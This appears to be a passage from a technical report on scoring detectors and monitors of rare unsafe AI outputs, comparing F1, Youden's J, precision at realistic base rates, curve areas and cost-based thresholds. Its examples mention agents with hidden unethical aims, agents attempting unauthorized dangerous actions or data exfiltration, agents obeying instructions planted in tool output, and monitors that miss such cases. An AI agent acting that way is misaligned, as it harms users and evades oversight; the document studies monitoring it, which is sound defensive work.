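Tests of real detectors show how large these effects can be. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for hallucinated citations, references that a language model has made up or garbled. Conferences have begun to screen submissions for them. The benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries. The valid entries come mostly from machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the hallucinated ones by altering real entries or asking a language model to invent them, and took 108 from real cases.

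The main comparison covers 1,119 entries, of which 54% are hallucinated. Kim and colleagues gave twelve language models the same instructions and no access to outside databases. They used the measured error rates to calculate precision at a base rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for a conference. The table shows four of the models. J, the F1 at 2% and the row for flagging everything follow from the same error rates.

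| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | J | F1 on the benchmark | Precision at 2% | F1 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 0.755 | 0.893 | 10.4% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 0.426 | 0.766 | 4.0% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.209 | 0.727 | 2.6% | 0.05 |
| Flagging everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.703 | 2.0% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.426 | 0.627 | 16.3% | 0.24 |

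Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower F1 on the benchmark than flagging every entry would, but at a base rate of 2% it has the highest F1 and precision in the table. DeepSeek-V3.2's benchmark F1 of 0.727 is only slightly above the score for flagging every entry, and at a 2% base rate about 38 of every 39 entries it flagged would be valid.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also have the same J, 0.426. To find one bad reference, an editor would check 25 flagged references with GPT-5.1 and about six with Gemini, but Gemini would miss more than half of the bad references and GPT-5.1 only a sixth. Whether the two are equally good, as J implies, depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a wasted check.

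Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation for base rates from 1% to 5%. Over that range, precision rose from 2.0% to 9.7% for GPT-5.1 and from 8.8% to 33% for Gemini. The order of the checkers stayed essentially the same, as the odds formula predicts. Kim and colleagues conclude that a checker's rank on precision depends on its ratio of recall to false positive rate, and that the base rate determines whether the checker is usable at all.

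The 2% figure may be too high. In the audit that prompted the work, the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Each paper has many references, so the share of individual references that are fabricated could be far below 2%. If it were 0.1%, even Gemini's precision would be under 1%. The error rates can also change. On papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than its training data, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of valid entries, up from 41%.

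Kim and colleagues also achieved a lower false positive rate with a rule-based checker that looks references up in databases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as that model, the combination had a recall of 0.990 and a false positive rate of 0.037, which gives a precision of about 35% at a 2% base rate. They treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark.

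### Monitors for agents at an 8% base rate

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same calculation to monitors for AI agents. It has 1,000 paired trajectories in which an agent does a task either honestly or with a hidden unethical aim, such as rigging university admissions. The monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict whether the agent will act unethically. GPT-5-mini wrote the trajectories, half of which are unethical.

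The researchers first compared monitors by F1 on this balanced set. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is the F1 a monitor gets by flagging everything. That score was higher than those of GPT-4o (0.613) and every specialized safety classifier in the test (0.261 at most).

They then used the formula above to calculate precision at a base rate of 8%. They required a useful monitor to miss no more than 25% of unethical trajectories and to be correct in at least 70% of its flags.

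| Monitor | F1 on the balanced set | Unethical trajectories missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 89.6% |

None of these monitors meets both conditions, and neither do two reasoning versions of the Qwen models. GPT-5.4 comes close and passes in one subject area, academia.

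Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 in the table on the balanced set, but about two in three of its flags would be wrong at an 8% base rate. Its F1 would then be about 0.50, against 0.82 for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 would rank higher. On the balanced set, gpt-oss-120B has a much lower F1 than a monitor that flags everything, yet nearly 90% of its flags would be correct at an 8% base rate. Its F1 is low because it misses most of the unethical trajectories, which lowers F1 sharply when half the items are unethical.

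The 8% comes from studies of how often users make malicious requests. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave, and use it as the closest substitute they could find. It is about 25 times the highest rate that OpenAI measured for a single kind of misbehaviour, so the 70% condition is much easier to meet here than it would be in most deployment streams. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct meets it with a precision of 89%, but with the same error rates and a base rate of one in a thousand, its precision would be about 9%. GPT-5.4's precision of 100% means that it raised no false alarms in the test, which can't establish a false positive rate of zero for millions of outputs.

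### Objections to F1

F1 has been criticized for more than its sensitivity to base rates. In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) trace the score to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on document search and find that researchers in many other fields adopted it without explaining why it suited them.

Their best-known objection is that F1 ignores true negatives (correct passes). They illustrate this with three classifiers tested on 300 positive and 700 negative items. All three have an F1 of 0.769, although they make very different mistakes. The last two columns show the results the same error rates would give at a base rate of 0.1%.

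| Catches | False alarms | Correct passes | J | Precision at 0.1% | F1 at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 600 | 0.69 | 0.6% | 0.012 |
| 195 | 12 | 688 | 0.63 | 3.7% | 0.069 |
| 280 | 148 | 552 | 0.72 | 0.4% | 0.009 |

When the positive items become rare, the classifiers no longer tie. The one with only 12 false alarms has by far the highest F1, although it has the lowest J. Christen and colleagues therefore advise against ever reporting F1 without precision and recall.

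F1 also depends on which class is called positive. At a base rate of 0.1%, the example detector's F1 is 0.151 with unsafe outputs as the positive class and 0.995 with safe outputs as the positive class, even though its decisions are the same. Someone evaluating a detector of unsafe outputs will usually know which class to call positive, so this is mainly a problem when a paper doesn't specify its choice.

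The harmonic mean has a weak justification too. Precision and recall each estimate a probability, but their harmonic mean isn't the probability of anything. Van Rijsbergen argued that users will give up some precision for more recall, but less willingly with each further trade. The harmonic mean fits that pattern, but so does the geometric mean, and Christen and colleagues consider the choice arbitrary. For people who want a number with a plain meaning, they recommend a ratio Gilbert proposed for tornado forecasts, which is catches divided by the sum of catches, false alarms and misses. For the example detector it is 0.082, meaning that 8.2% of the outputs that are unsafe or flagged are both. This ratio is easier to interpret than F1, but it produces the same rankings, so it doesn't fix F1's other problems.

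A less familiar objection matters more for rare outputs. F1 is also an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision, in which recall has the weight:

p = π ÷ (π + flag rate)

So the weight on recall depends on how many items the detector flags. For the example detector, recall gets 52% of the weight at a base rate of one half and 8% at a base rate of 0.1%. The weight also differs between two detectors on the same stream if one flags more items than the other. Christen and colleagues compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler. They suggest setting the detectors' thresholds so that they all flag the same number of items, which gives recall the same weight for each. A team with a fixed number of reviewers might well want to do this anyway.

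F1 ignores true negatives, and its defenders argue that it should. Someone searching a library doesn't care how many irrelevant books stay on the shelves, and a search engine shouldn't score better because the library has bought more of them. Christen and colleagues accept this argument for problems with very imbalanced classes, where the larger class is of no interest.

Suppose a deployment stream adds another million outputs to the million in the example, all so clearly harmless, such as unit conversions, that the detector flags none of them. Reviewers see the same 10,890 flags, and the detector still misses the same 100 unsafe outputs, so precision and F1 stay the same. The false positive rate halves, however, which raises J from 0.89 to 0.895 and doubles the likelihood ratio from 90 to 180. Precision doesn't change because the base rate has also halved, which offsets the higher likelihood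 ratio. J rises only because the extra outputs were easy to classify. It can therefore change with the mix of safe outputs, even though it doesn't depend on the base rate as such.

Christen and colleagues reply that correct passes (true negatives) matter to the people involved, since healthy patients want to know that they don't have cancer. But F1 counts the healthy patients whom a test wrongly flags. In a fixed test set, the number of correct passes is the number of safe items minus the false alarms, so counting them separately adds no information about the detector's mistakes. This weakens the objection about true negatives for detectors of rare outputs. The shifting weights are a more serious fault, because they make it hard to tell what trade-off F1 rewards.

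### Areas under whole curves

F1, precision and J each describe a detector at a single threshold. Researchers who haven't chosen a threshold often report the area under a curve instead, and they have debated for years whether to use the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random unsafe output scores higher than a random safe one, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. A precision-recall curve plots precision at each level of recall, and the area under it equals the base rate when scores are random.

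Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for precision. In one example, a classifier has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 on 20 items. With ten positives and ten negatives, its precision and F1 are both 0.6. With five positives and 15 negatives, precision falls to 0.33 and F1 to 0.43, but the classifier's point on the ROC plot doesn't move. They worry that readers who see a good ROC curve will expect most of the flags to be right.

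*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison using whole curves. It uses a balanced set of 200 items and a set of 10,000 items with a 1% base rate, with the same distribution of scores within each class. The ROC curves coincide, but average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, changes. Even at the 1% base rate, it is far above the 0.01 expected from random scores, so a detector that ranks outputs well can still have a low average precision.

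In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that many people are wrong to conclude that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better way to compare models whenever one class is rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only sources that didn't make it.

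Their proof starts by drawing an unsafe item at random and setting the threshold at its score. Averaged over all such draws:

ROC area = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − average of [(1 − π)F ÷ flag rate]

Precision divides by the flag rate, which gives extra weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the detector flags few outputs. For example, suppose a detector ranks ten outputs from highest score to lowest, and the unsafe ones are second and tenth. The ROC area is 0.44 and average precision is 0.35. Moving the upper unsafe output from second to first raises the ROC area to 0.50, and so does moving the lower one from tenth to ninth. Average precision rises to 0.60 when the upper one moves, but only to 0.36 when the lower one does.

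McDermott and colleagues therefore say that the choice between the ROC area and the precision-recall area should depend on which mistakes matter in use, not on how rare the positive class is. They recommend the ROC area for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for uses such as cancer screening, where a miss is so harmful that doctors will choose a low threshold. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive and people look only at the top-ranked cases, as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly experiments.

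The two sides disagree partly because they address different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier are concerned with what readers infer from the value they see, while McDermott and colleagues are concerned with which model ranks higher. McDermott and colleagues point out that a misleadingly high score does not harm a ranking if every model gets one.

For an alert queue, there is a case for preferring the area under the precision-recall curve to the area under the ROC curve. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a false positive rate of 1% means about ten false alarms for every unsafe output. The other 99% of the ROC plot's horizontal axis covers thresholds that would produce more false alarms than most review teams could handle, yet improvements there count fully towards the ROC area. Rarity therefore matters indirectly, because it limits developers to high thresholds. Even a team that is very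 worried about missing unsafe outputs can't set its threshold as low as a cancer clinic can.

Selecting a detector by its precision-recall area can favour groups with higher base rates. McDermott and colleagues prove that, if a model's probabilities are accurate in the group with the lower base rate, the area increasingly favours corrections in the group with the high base rate as the lower rate approaches zero. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for that area helped the 5% group and, in one version, made the ranking within the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar, and the effect grew with the gap between them. For a safety detector, the groups might be languages or topics, and selecting on this area could produce a detector that performs poorly on those where unsafe outputs are rarest.

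### Recalculating a score at a reference base rate

Like F1, a precision-recall area measured on a balanced test set doesn't apply to a stream in which unsafe outputs are rare. Siblini and colleagues (2019) offer a simple correction in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*. They work on payment fraud, where the share of fraudulent transactions can change tenfold from one day to the next. When precision drops, they want to know whether the detector has got worse or fraud has just become rarer.

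Their solution is to choose a reference base rate, π₀, and reweight the false alarms as if the test set had that rate:

calibrated precision = catches ÷ (catches + w × false alarms), where w = π(1 − π₀) ÷ [π₀(1 − π)]

On a test set of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe outputs, the example detector catches 900 unsafe outputs and raises 10 false alarms. For a reference rate of 0.1%, w is 999, so calibrated precision is 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990), or 0.083. This matches the precision in the original stream of a million outputs. The calculation is the precision formula from the start of the section with π₀ in place of π, and *PreAct-Bench* uses it too. Putting calibrated precision into the usual formulas gives a calibrated F1 and a calibrated area under the precision-recall curve.

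Siblini and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated items. As the base rate fell from 50% to 0.1%, the ordinary scores dropped steeply while the calibrated scores stayed nearly flat. On real credit card data, where 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, their formula closely matched the average result of an older method that randomly discards items until the test set has the desired base rate.

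The reference rate also affects which detector ranks first. The researchers ranked 30 models with several scores on each of about 600 public datasets, most of them fairly balanced. The rankings were similar, with an average correlation of at least 0.81 between any two scores. But on the four datasets with base rates below 1%, many of the scores ranked different models first. On those datasets, scores calibrated to a reference rate of 50% ranked models more like the ROC area than like the original precision-based scores, because the calibration made false alarms lower the score less.

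They therefore advise against using a base rate of 50% by default. For monitoring a detector over time, they suggest using the average base rate from past data. A supplier and a customer can agree on a rate in their contract, so that neither is blamed for a change in the amount of fraud. Before a launch, they recommend using the lowest base rate the developers expect, since this gives the lowest precision the detector should have if its error rates hold.

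## The error costs behind each score, and what they select

Recalculating precision for a realistic base rate shows how a detector would perform at one threshold. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on how much worse it is to miss an unsafe output than to flag a safe one. A developer who picks the threshold with the highest J or F1 is also assuming how much worse a miss is, often without noticing.

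### The costs behind J

Let a false alarm cost one unit and a miss cost c units, so that one miss is as bad as c false alarms. The expected cost per output is:

cost = π·c·(1 − T) + (1 − π)·F

The formula treats correct decisions as free and assumes that costs add up, so ten false alarms are ten times as bad as one.

Moving the threshold changes only T and F. Drop the constant π·c, divide by 1 − π, and the cheapest threshold turns out to be the one that maximizes:

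[π·c ÷ (1 − π)] × T − F

J is T − F, so the two expressions match only if the part in brackets equals one:

c = (1 − π) ÷ π

With any other c, recall has a different weight in the two expressions, and they generally peak at different thresholds. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the weights match only if c is 999. The trade-off J implies therefore depends on the base rate, even though J's value does not.

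*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) gives the same proof for medical tests. Youden's original article said the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable, but Smits shows that this is true only when half the population is ill. If a quarter of the population is ill, maximizing J treats one missed patient as equal to three false alarms. Smits doubts that anyone's values work this way. An oncologist who used J to set thresholds for lung cancer would weigh a missed cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

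OpenAI's published rates give a similar result for chatbots. A developer who maximized J for each category would be treating one miss as equivalent to about 900 false alarms for disallowed sexual content and about 27,000 for unsafe assistance with self-harm. The self-harm figure is higher only because those outputs are rarer. An even rarer fault would get a higher figure, even if it were trivial.

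Developers do set thresholds by maximizing J. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers for toxic text and called the threshold with the highest J "the optimal decision boundary". They used 10,000 harmful exchanges and 100 benign ones. Maximizing J on this data counts one false alarm as much as 100 misses. Using the same threshold in a stream where one output in a thousand is unsafe treats one miss as equal to 999 false alarms. With only 100 benign exchanges, the measured false positive rate changes in steps of at least one percentage point, or about 10,000 false alarms per million outputs in that stream.

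The cost rule has a simpler form for a single output. If the output has a probability p of being unsafe, leaving it alone costs p·c on average and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

p > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If c is (1 − π) ÷ π, the right-hand side is π. Maximizing J therefore means flagging every output that is more likely than average to be unsafe. At a base rate of one in a thousand, that includes outputs with a 99.8% chance of being safe.

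For this reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise clinicians to base the threshold on the consequences of treating or not treating a patient, rather than on J. Smits does accept J for screening a population for a rare disease, when a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. The equivalent for AI outputs would be a detector that uses little compute and passes its flags to a more careful one, since a false alarm would then do little harm.

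### The costs behind F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derived the matching rule for F1 in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. The rule assumes calibrated probabilities, meaning that, for example, 20% of outputs with a score of 0.2 are unsafe.

If the detector flags one more output, which has probability p of being unsafe, the numerator of F1 (twice the catches) grows by 2p on average, and the denominator (flags plus unsafe outputs) grows by one. F1 rises if 2p is greater than the current F1, so flagging more outputs raises F1 until p falls to half of F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best achievable F1, which means it is never above 0.5.

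Setting this threshold equal to 1 ÷ (1 + c) gives the cost of a miss that F1 implies:

c = 2 ÷ (best F1) − 1

Maximizing F1 counts a miss as 1.5 false alarms if the detector's best F1 is 0.8, and as 19 if its best F1 is 0.1. The relative weight of a miss therefore depends on the quality of the detector. A developer who switches to a better detector and maximizes F1 again gives a miss less weight, although it does as much harm as before. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary cost-based rules, where the cut-off depends only on the costs of the two errors.

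They also point out that when maximizing F1, whether an output gets flagged depends on the other outputs in its batch. An item with a probability of 0.1 would be flagged if every other item scored lower, but not in a large batch where all the others score 0.5, because the best F1 there is about 2/3, which puts the threshold at about 1/3. A useless detector gets its best F1 by flagging everything, so at a base rate of one in a thousand, maximizing F1 can produce 999 false alarms for each catch. Lipton and colleagues found this problem when assigning 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. Maximizing the average F1 across labels led a classifier to assign a rare label often if it had lost the information needed to recognize that label.

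### One detector at three thresholds

Suppose a detector's scores for safe outputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for unsafe outputs follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 3. The stream again has 1,000 unsafe outputs in 1,000,000.

An unsafe output is exp(3t − 4.5) times as likely as a safe one to score t. J is highest where this ratio equals one, at t = 1.5, halfway between the two means. The cost is lowest where the ratio equals 999 ÷ c, which is at t = 2.27 for c = 100. F1 is highest at t = 3.35, where an output has about a 21% chance of being unsafe. This is half the best F1 of 0.41, consistent with the rule.

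| Threshold chosen for | Catches | False alarms | Precision | J | F1 | Total cost if c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest J | 933 | 66,700 | 1.4% | 0.87 | 0.03 | 73,400 |
| Lowest cost | 768 | 11,700 | 6.2% | 0.76 | 0.11 | 34,900 |
| Highest F1 | 363 | 400 | 47% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 64,100 |

Without a detector, the 1,000 misses would cost 100,000. The J threshold reduces this by only about a quarter because reviewers must handle 66,700 false alarms. The F1 threshold reduces it by about a third because it lets nearly two-thirds of the unsafe outputs through. The threshold with the lowest total cost lies between them, and neither score is near its maximum there.

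The choice between the two scores depends on c. The F1 threshold does less harm than the J threshold if a miss is less harmful than about 116 false alarms, and the J threshold does less harm if a miss is worse than that. The next table gives the value of c at which each choice would be right for this detector.

| Base rate | c implied by J | c implied by F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.4 |
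| 1% | 99 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 8.0 |

On a balanced test set, the two scores imply almost the same error costs, so a developer who tries both will find little difference. At a base rate of 0.1%, the implied costs differ by a factor of about 260.

If unsafe outputs become ten times rarer, falling to 100 in a million, and a miss is still as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold should rise, but the J threshold stays the same. At that threshold, the detector would catch 93 of the 100 unsafe outputs and raise about 66,800 false alarms. Counting each miss as 100 false alarms, the total loss would be about 67,500. It would be 10,000 with the detector switched off and about 6,300 at the best threshold.

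### When F1 reverses the order of two detectors

The same costs affect the choice between detectors. Take two detectors, A and B, and let A have the higher recall. A has the higher F1 if:

T_A ÷ [π + πT_A + (1 − π)F_A] > T_B ÷ [π + πT_B + (1 − π)F_B]

Multiply both sides by the two denominators, and the term πT_A·T_B cancels. What remains rearranges to:

π ÷ (1 − π) > (T_B·F_A − T_A·F_B) ÷ (T_A − T_B)

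If A also has the higher likelihood ratio, the right-hand side is negative and A has the higher F1 at every base rate. Otherwise there is a crossing point, with A ahead above it and B ahead below. (For the two judges that Collot and colleagues compared, the crossing is near 11.5%, just above the 8.3% in their data.)

Claude Code's auto mode is a useful real example because Anthropic published error rates for two versions of the same detector. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. The second stage reasons only about the actions the first flagged before deciding on them.

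Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and misses on 52 real cases of "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. The other rows in the table follow from these rates.

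| | First stage alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.934 | 0.83 |
| False positive rate | 0.085 | 0.004 |
| Youden's J | 0.849 | 0.826 |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 208 |
| F1 at a base rate of 50% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| F1 at a base rate of 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Misses per million actions, at 0.1% | 66 | 170 |
| Wrongful blocks per million actions, at 0.1% | 84,900 | 4,000 |

The first stage has a slightly higher J. For F1, the right-hand side of the formula is (0.83 × 0.085 − 0.934 × 0.004) ÷ 0.104, or 0.64, which corresponds to a base rate of 39%. The full pipeline has the higher F1 at any base rate below 39%, and dangerous actions surely make up far less than that share of what a coding agent does.

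At a base rate of one in a thousand, using the first stage alone would stop another 104 dangerous actions per million, but it would also block about 81,000 more harmless ones. That is about 780 wrongful blocks for each extra catch, so the first stage alone is better only if a miss is more than 780 times as bad as a wrongful block. J ranks it higher because maximizing J weights a miss 999 times as heavily as a wrongful block.

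A figure of 780 isn't absurd, since Anthropic says that a wrongful block usually leads to a single retry, whereas a miss could mean a deleted database. But the cost formula treats every block as equally bad, and in Claude Code the 20th block in a session is worse than the others because it makes the agent stop and wait for the user. With the first stage alone, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with about 5,000 for the full pipeline.

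The 52 cases are too few to show which version has the higher J. The gap of 0.023 equals 1.2 cases, so the order would reverse if the full pipeline had caught two more. Nine misses in 52 is 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which probably inflates its measured recall.

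The break-even figure of 780 wrongful blocks is just as uncertain. Since the second stage only checks what the first has flagged, the whole difference in recall comes from the five or six dangerous actions that the second stage let through. With so few, the true difference could plausibly be from 4 to 23 percentage points, which puts the break-even between about 350 and 1,900 wrongful blocks.

J ranks the two detectors in the opposite order on Anthropic's other test, which used 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders. The first stage missed 1.8% of them and the full pipeline missed 5.7%. With the same false positive rates as before, J is 0.897 for the first stage and 0.939 for the full pipeline.

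The ranking by F1 at low base rates is much more certain, because it depends mostly on the false positive rates, which were measured on 10,000 actions. Even if the full pipeline's true miss rate for dangerous actions were 30%, its F1 at a base rate of one in a thousand would be about 0.25, more than ten times the first stage's.

### Caps on the false positive rate

Many developers avoid assigning a cost to misses by capping the false positive rate and then catching as many unsafe outputs as they can. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) recommends this for probes that monitor AI agents, with declared costs and benefits as the alternative. A cap suits teams that can review only a limited number of alerts. When unsafe outputs are rare, nearly all alerts are false alarms, so capping the false positive rate comes close to capping the number of alerts.

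A cap still implies a cost. For the detector with two normal distributions, at a base rate of 0.1%, the results are:

| Cap on the false positive rate | Catches | False alarms | Implied c | Total cost if c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 912 | 49,950 | 650 | 58,700 |
| 1% | 750 | 9,990 | 84 | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 464 | 999 | 8.5 | 54,600 |

The 1% cap happens to be almost ideal if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, but it might not be with a different detector or base rate. Van Calster and colleagues object to minimum levels of sensitivity or specificity because the tolerable level of one error rate depends on the other and on the base rate. Their objection is strongest when the cap is just a round number. If the cap comes from a real limit on staff, a team can't choose the threshold with the lowest error cost, because nobody would review the extra flags. Calculating the implied c is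 still useful then, since a very low value suggests that the team should hire more reviewers.

To detect attacks hidden in prompts, Goehausen and Sousa (2026, *GATE AI*) choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false positive rate of at most 1%. They set the cap at 1% because operators report that above roughly this rate people start to ignore the alerts or bypass the detector. But the share of alerts that are false also depends on the base rate. About 73% of the test items are attacks, judging by the F1 of 84.44% that the paper gives for flagging everything. With a 1% false positive rate, at least 99 in 100 alerts on this test set are right if recall is high, but at least ten in eleven would be wrong if only one item in a thousand were an attack.

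A threshold chosen by J can be stricter than one chosen by a cap on the false positive rate. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) compared the two for a detector of text written by language models, using a cap of 1%. On four test sets, the J threshold had false positive rates of 0% to 0.2%, against 0.8% to 1.3% for the capped one. The detector separates human and machine text so well that J peaks at a very strict threshold. On text from Google's PaLM, the J threshold had lower recall, at 85.7% against 92.1%. On the other three sets, both thresholds caught at least 99.5% of the machine text.

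If the base rate were one in a thousand and a miss were as bad as 100 false alarms, the J threshold would do much less total harm on those three sets, and the two thresholds would do about the same on PaLM. This comparison is rough because each test set has only 1,000 human texts, so a rate of 0.2% means two texts. Still, the harm from choosing a threshold by J depends on how much the two classes overlap, and it can be small for a nearly perfect detector.

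A threshold can also meet its cap on one set of data and exceed it on another. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) chose thresholds on 60% of its prompts so that the system would refuse no more than 10% of benign ones. On the remaining 40%, the system refused 14% of benign prompts. The overshoot was larger in one of Gao's tests, where probes predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20%. At a threshold meant for 5%, one probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed, even though its ROC area was 0.92.

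One safeguard is to demand statistical confidence before accepting a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes methods that keep the error rate within its limit either on average or with high probability. Gao uses the high-probability kind and calculates the minimum number of independent safe cases it needs:

m ≥ ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − cap)

Here δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the cap. With δ at 5%, a 5% cap needs at least 59 safe cases, a 1% cap 299 and a 0.1% cap about 3,000. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 safe cases, too few even for a 10% cap, so the method set no threshold. The calculation also assumes that the safe cases in deployment resemble those in the calibration data.

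### Putting the costs into the score

F-beta looks like a way to state how much a miss matters, since beta sets the weight on recall. The argument that Lipton and colleagues used for F1 gives a best threshold of F-beta ÷ (1 + β²), and the implied cost of a miss is:

c = (1 + β²) ÷ (best F-beta) − 1

So choosing beta doesn't determine how many false alarms a miss counts as, because that number also depends on the detector and the base rate. In the example with two normal distributions, the F2 threshold catches 495 unsafe outputs with about 1,300 false alarms. That threshold would be right if a miss were as bad as 11 false alarms. If a miss were as bad as 100, beta would have to be about 8. For auto mode at a base rate of one in a thousand, the first stage alone gets the higher F-beta only if beta is above 25. Few people would guess values this high, and the usual choice is 2.

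It is simpler to weight the two error rates directly, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that look for cyberattack requests in users' prompts. When choosing a threshold, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, because real attacks are very rare and they wanted almost no false alarms. In the cost formula, this ratio is (1 − π) ÷ (π·c). If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, their choice would treat one miss as being as bad as about 100 false alarms, a tenth of the number J implies.

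Kramár and colleagues had started with a ratio of 50 to 1, which would put c at about 20. The probe they selected with that ratio had a false positive rate of 0.21% on ordinary prompts in the test set, but missed 17% of plain attacks and 70% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. They found these miss rates far too high and changed the weights. With the final weights, the selected probe had a false positive rate of 0.7% and missed 9% of the plain attacks and 42% of the disguised ones. They also tried hard cut-offs for the false positive rate but found the results confusing, since a tiny change in a probe could push it over the limit.

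The weights also affected which detector had the lower weighted error. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as prompted classifiers, have no adjustable threshold, so their error rates were the same under both weightings. Pro, which raises fewer false alarms, had the lower weighted error with the original weights (0.94% against 1.32%). Flash, which catches more attacks, had the lower weighted error with the final weights (2.04% against 2.21%).

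Medical researchers put costs into a score with net benefit, which measures everything in catches:

net benefit = πT − (1 − π)F ÷ c

A detector that flags nothing has a net benefit of zero, so a detector with a negative net benefit does more harm than good. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the measure with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help decide whether a woman needs advanced surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so c is 9. Among 894 women, the model correctly identified 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones. Its net benefit is (414 − 164 ÷ 9) ÷ 894, or 0.44, slightly better than the 0.43 from giving every woman advanced surgery.

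Net benefit ranks detectors exactly as the cost formula does, but is easier to interpret. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) also proves this equivalence in more general terms. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that an increase of 0.01 is worth one more catch per 100 people with no extra false alarms. Because unsafe outputs are rare, net benefit is easier to follow per million outputs. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the thresholds in the earlier example have net benefits of about 266 catches per million for J, 359 for F1 and 651 for the lowest-cost threshold, out of a possible 1,000.

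J is a special case of this measure. *Novel decision-theoretic and risk-stratification metrics of predictive performance* (2017) shows that net benefit equals π × J when the threshold probability is the base rate. For other costs, the generalized Youden index in *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* weights the false positive rate to match. In the example with c at 100, that means maximizing T − 9.99F instead of T − F.

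Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should not reward a model for giving wrong probabilities, and it should either leave error costs out or account for them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both, and J failed the first. Their cancer model had been underestimating the risk of malignancy. When they corrected its probabilities, most of the scores that summarize classification at the 10% threshold, a group that includes F1 and J, got much worse. Net benefit doesn't penalize such a correction, because it counts the extra false alarms at their agreed cost.

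These criteria were written for models that give patients a probability, but many detectors produce scores that aren't probabilities. For those detectors, developers can use labelled data to find the threshold with the lowest expected cost. When a model is badly calibrated, this threshold can differ from the one implied by the agreed costs. For the uncorrected cancer model, the agreed costs implied a threshold of 10%, but a threshold of 6% had the lowest cost in the data.

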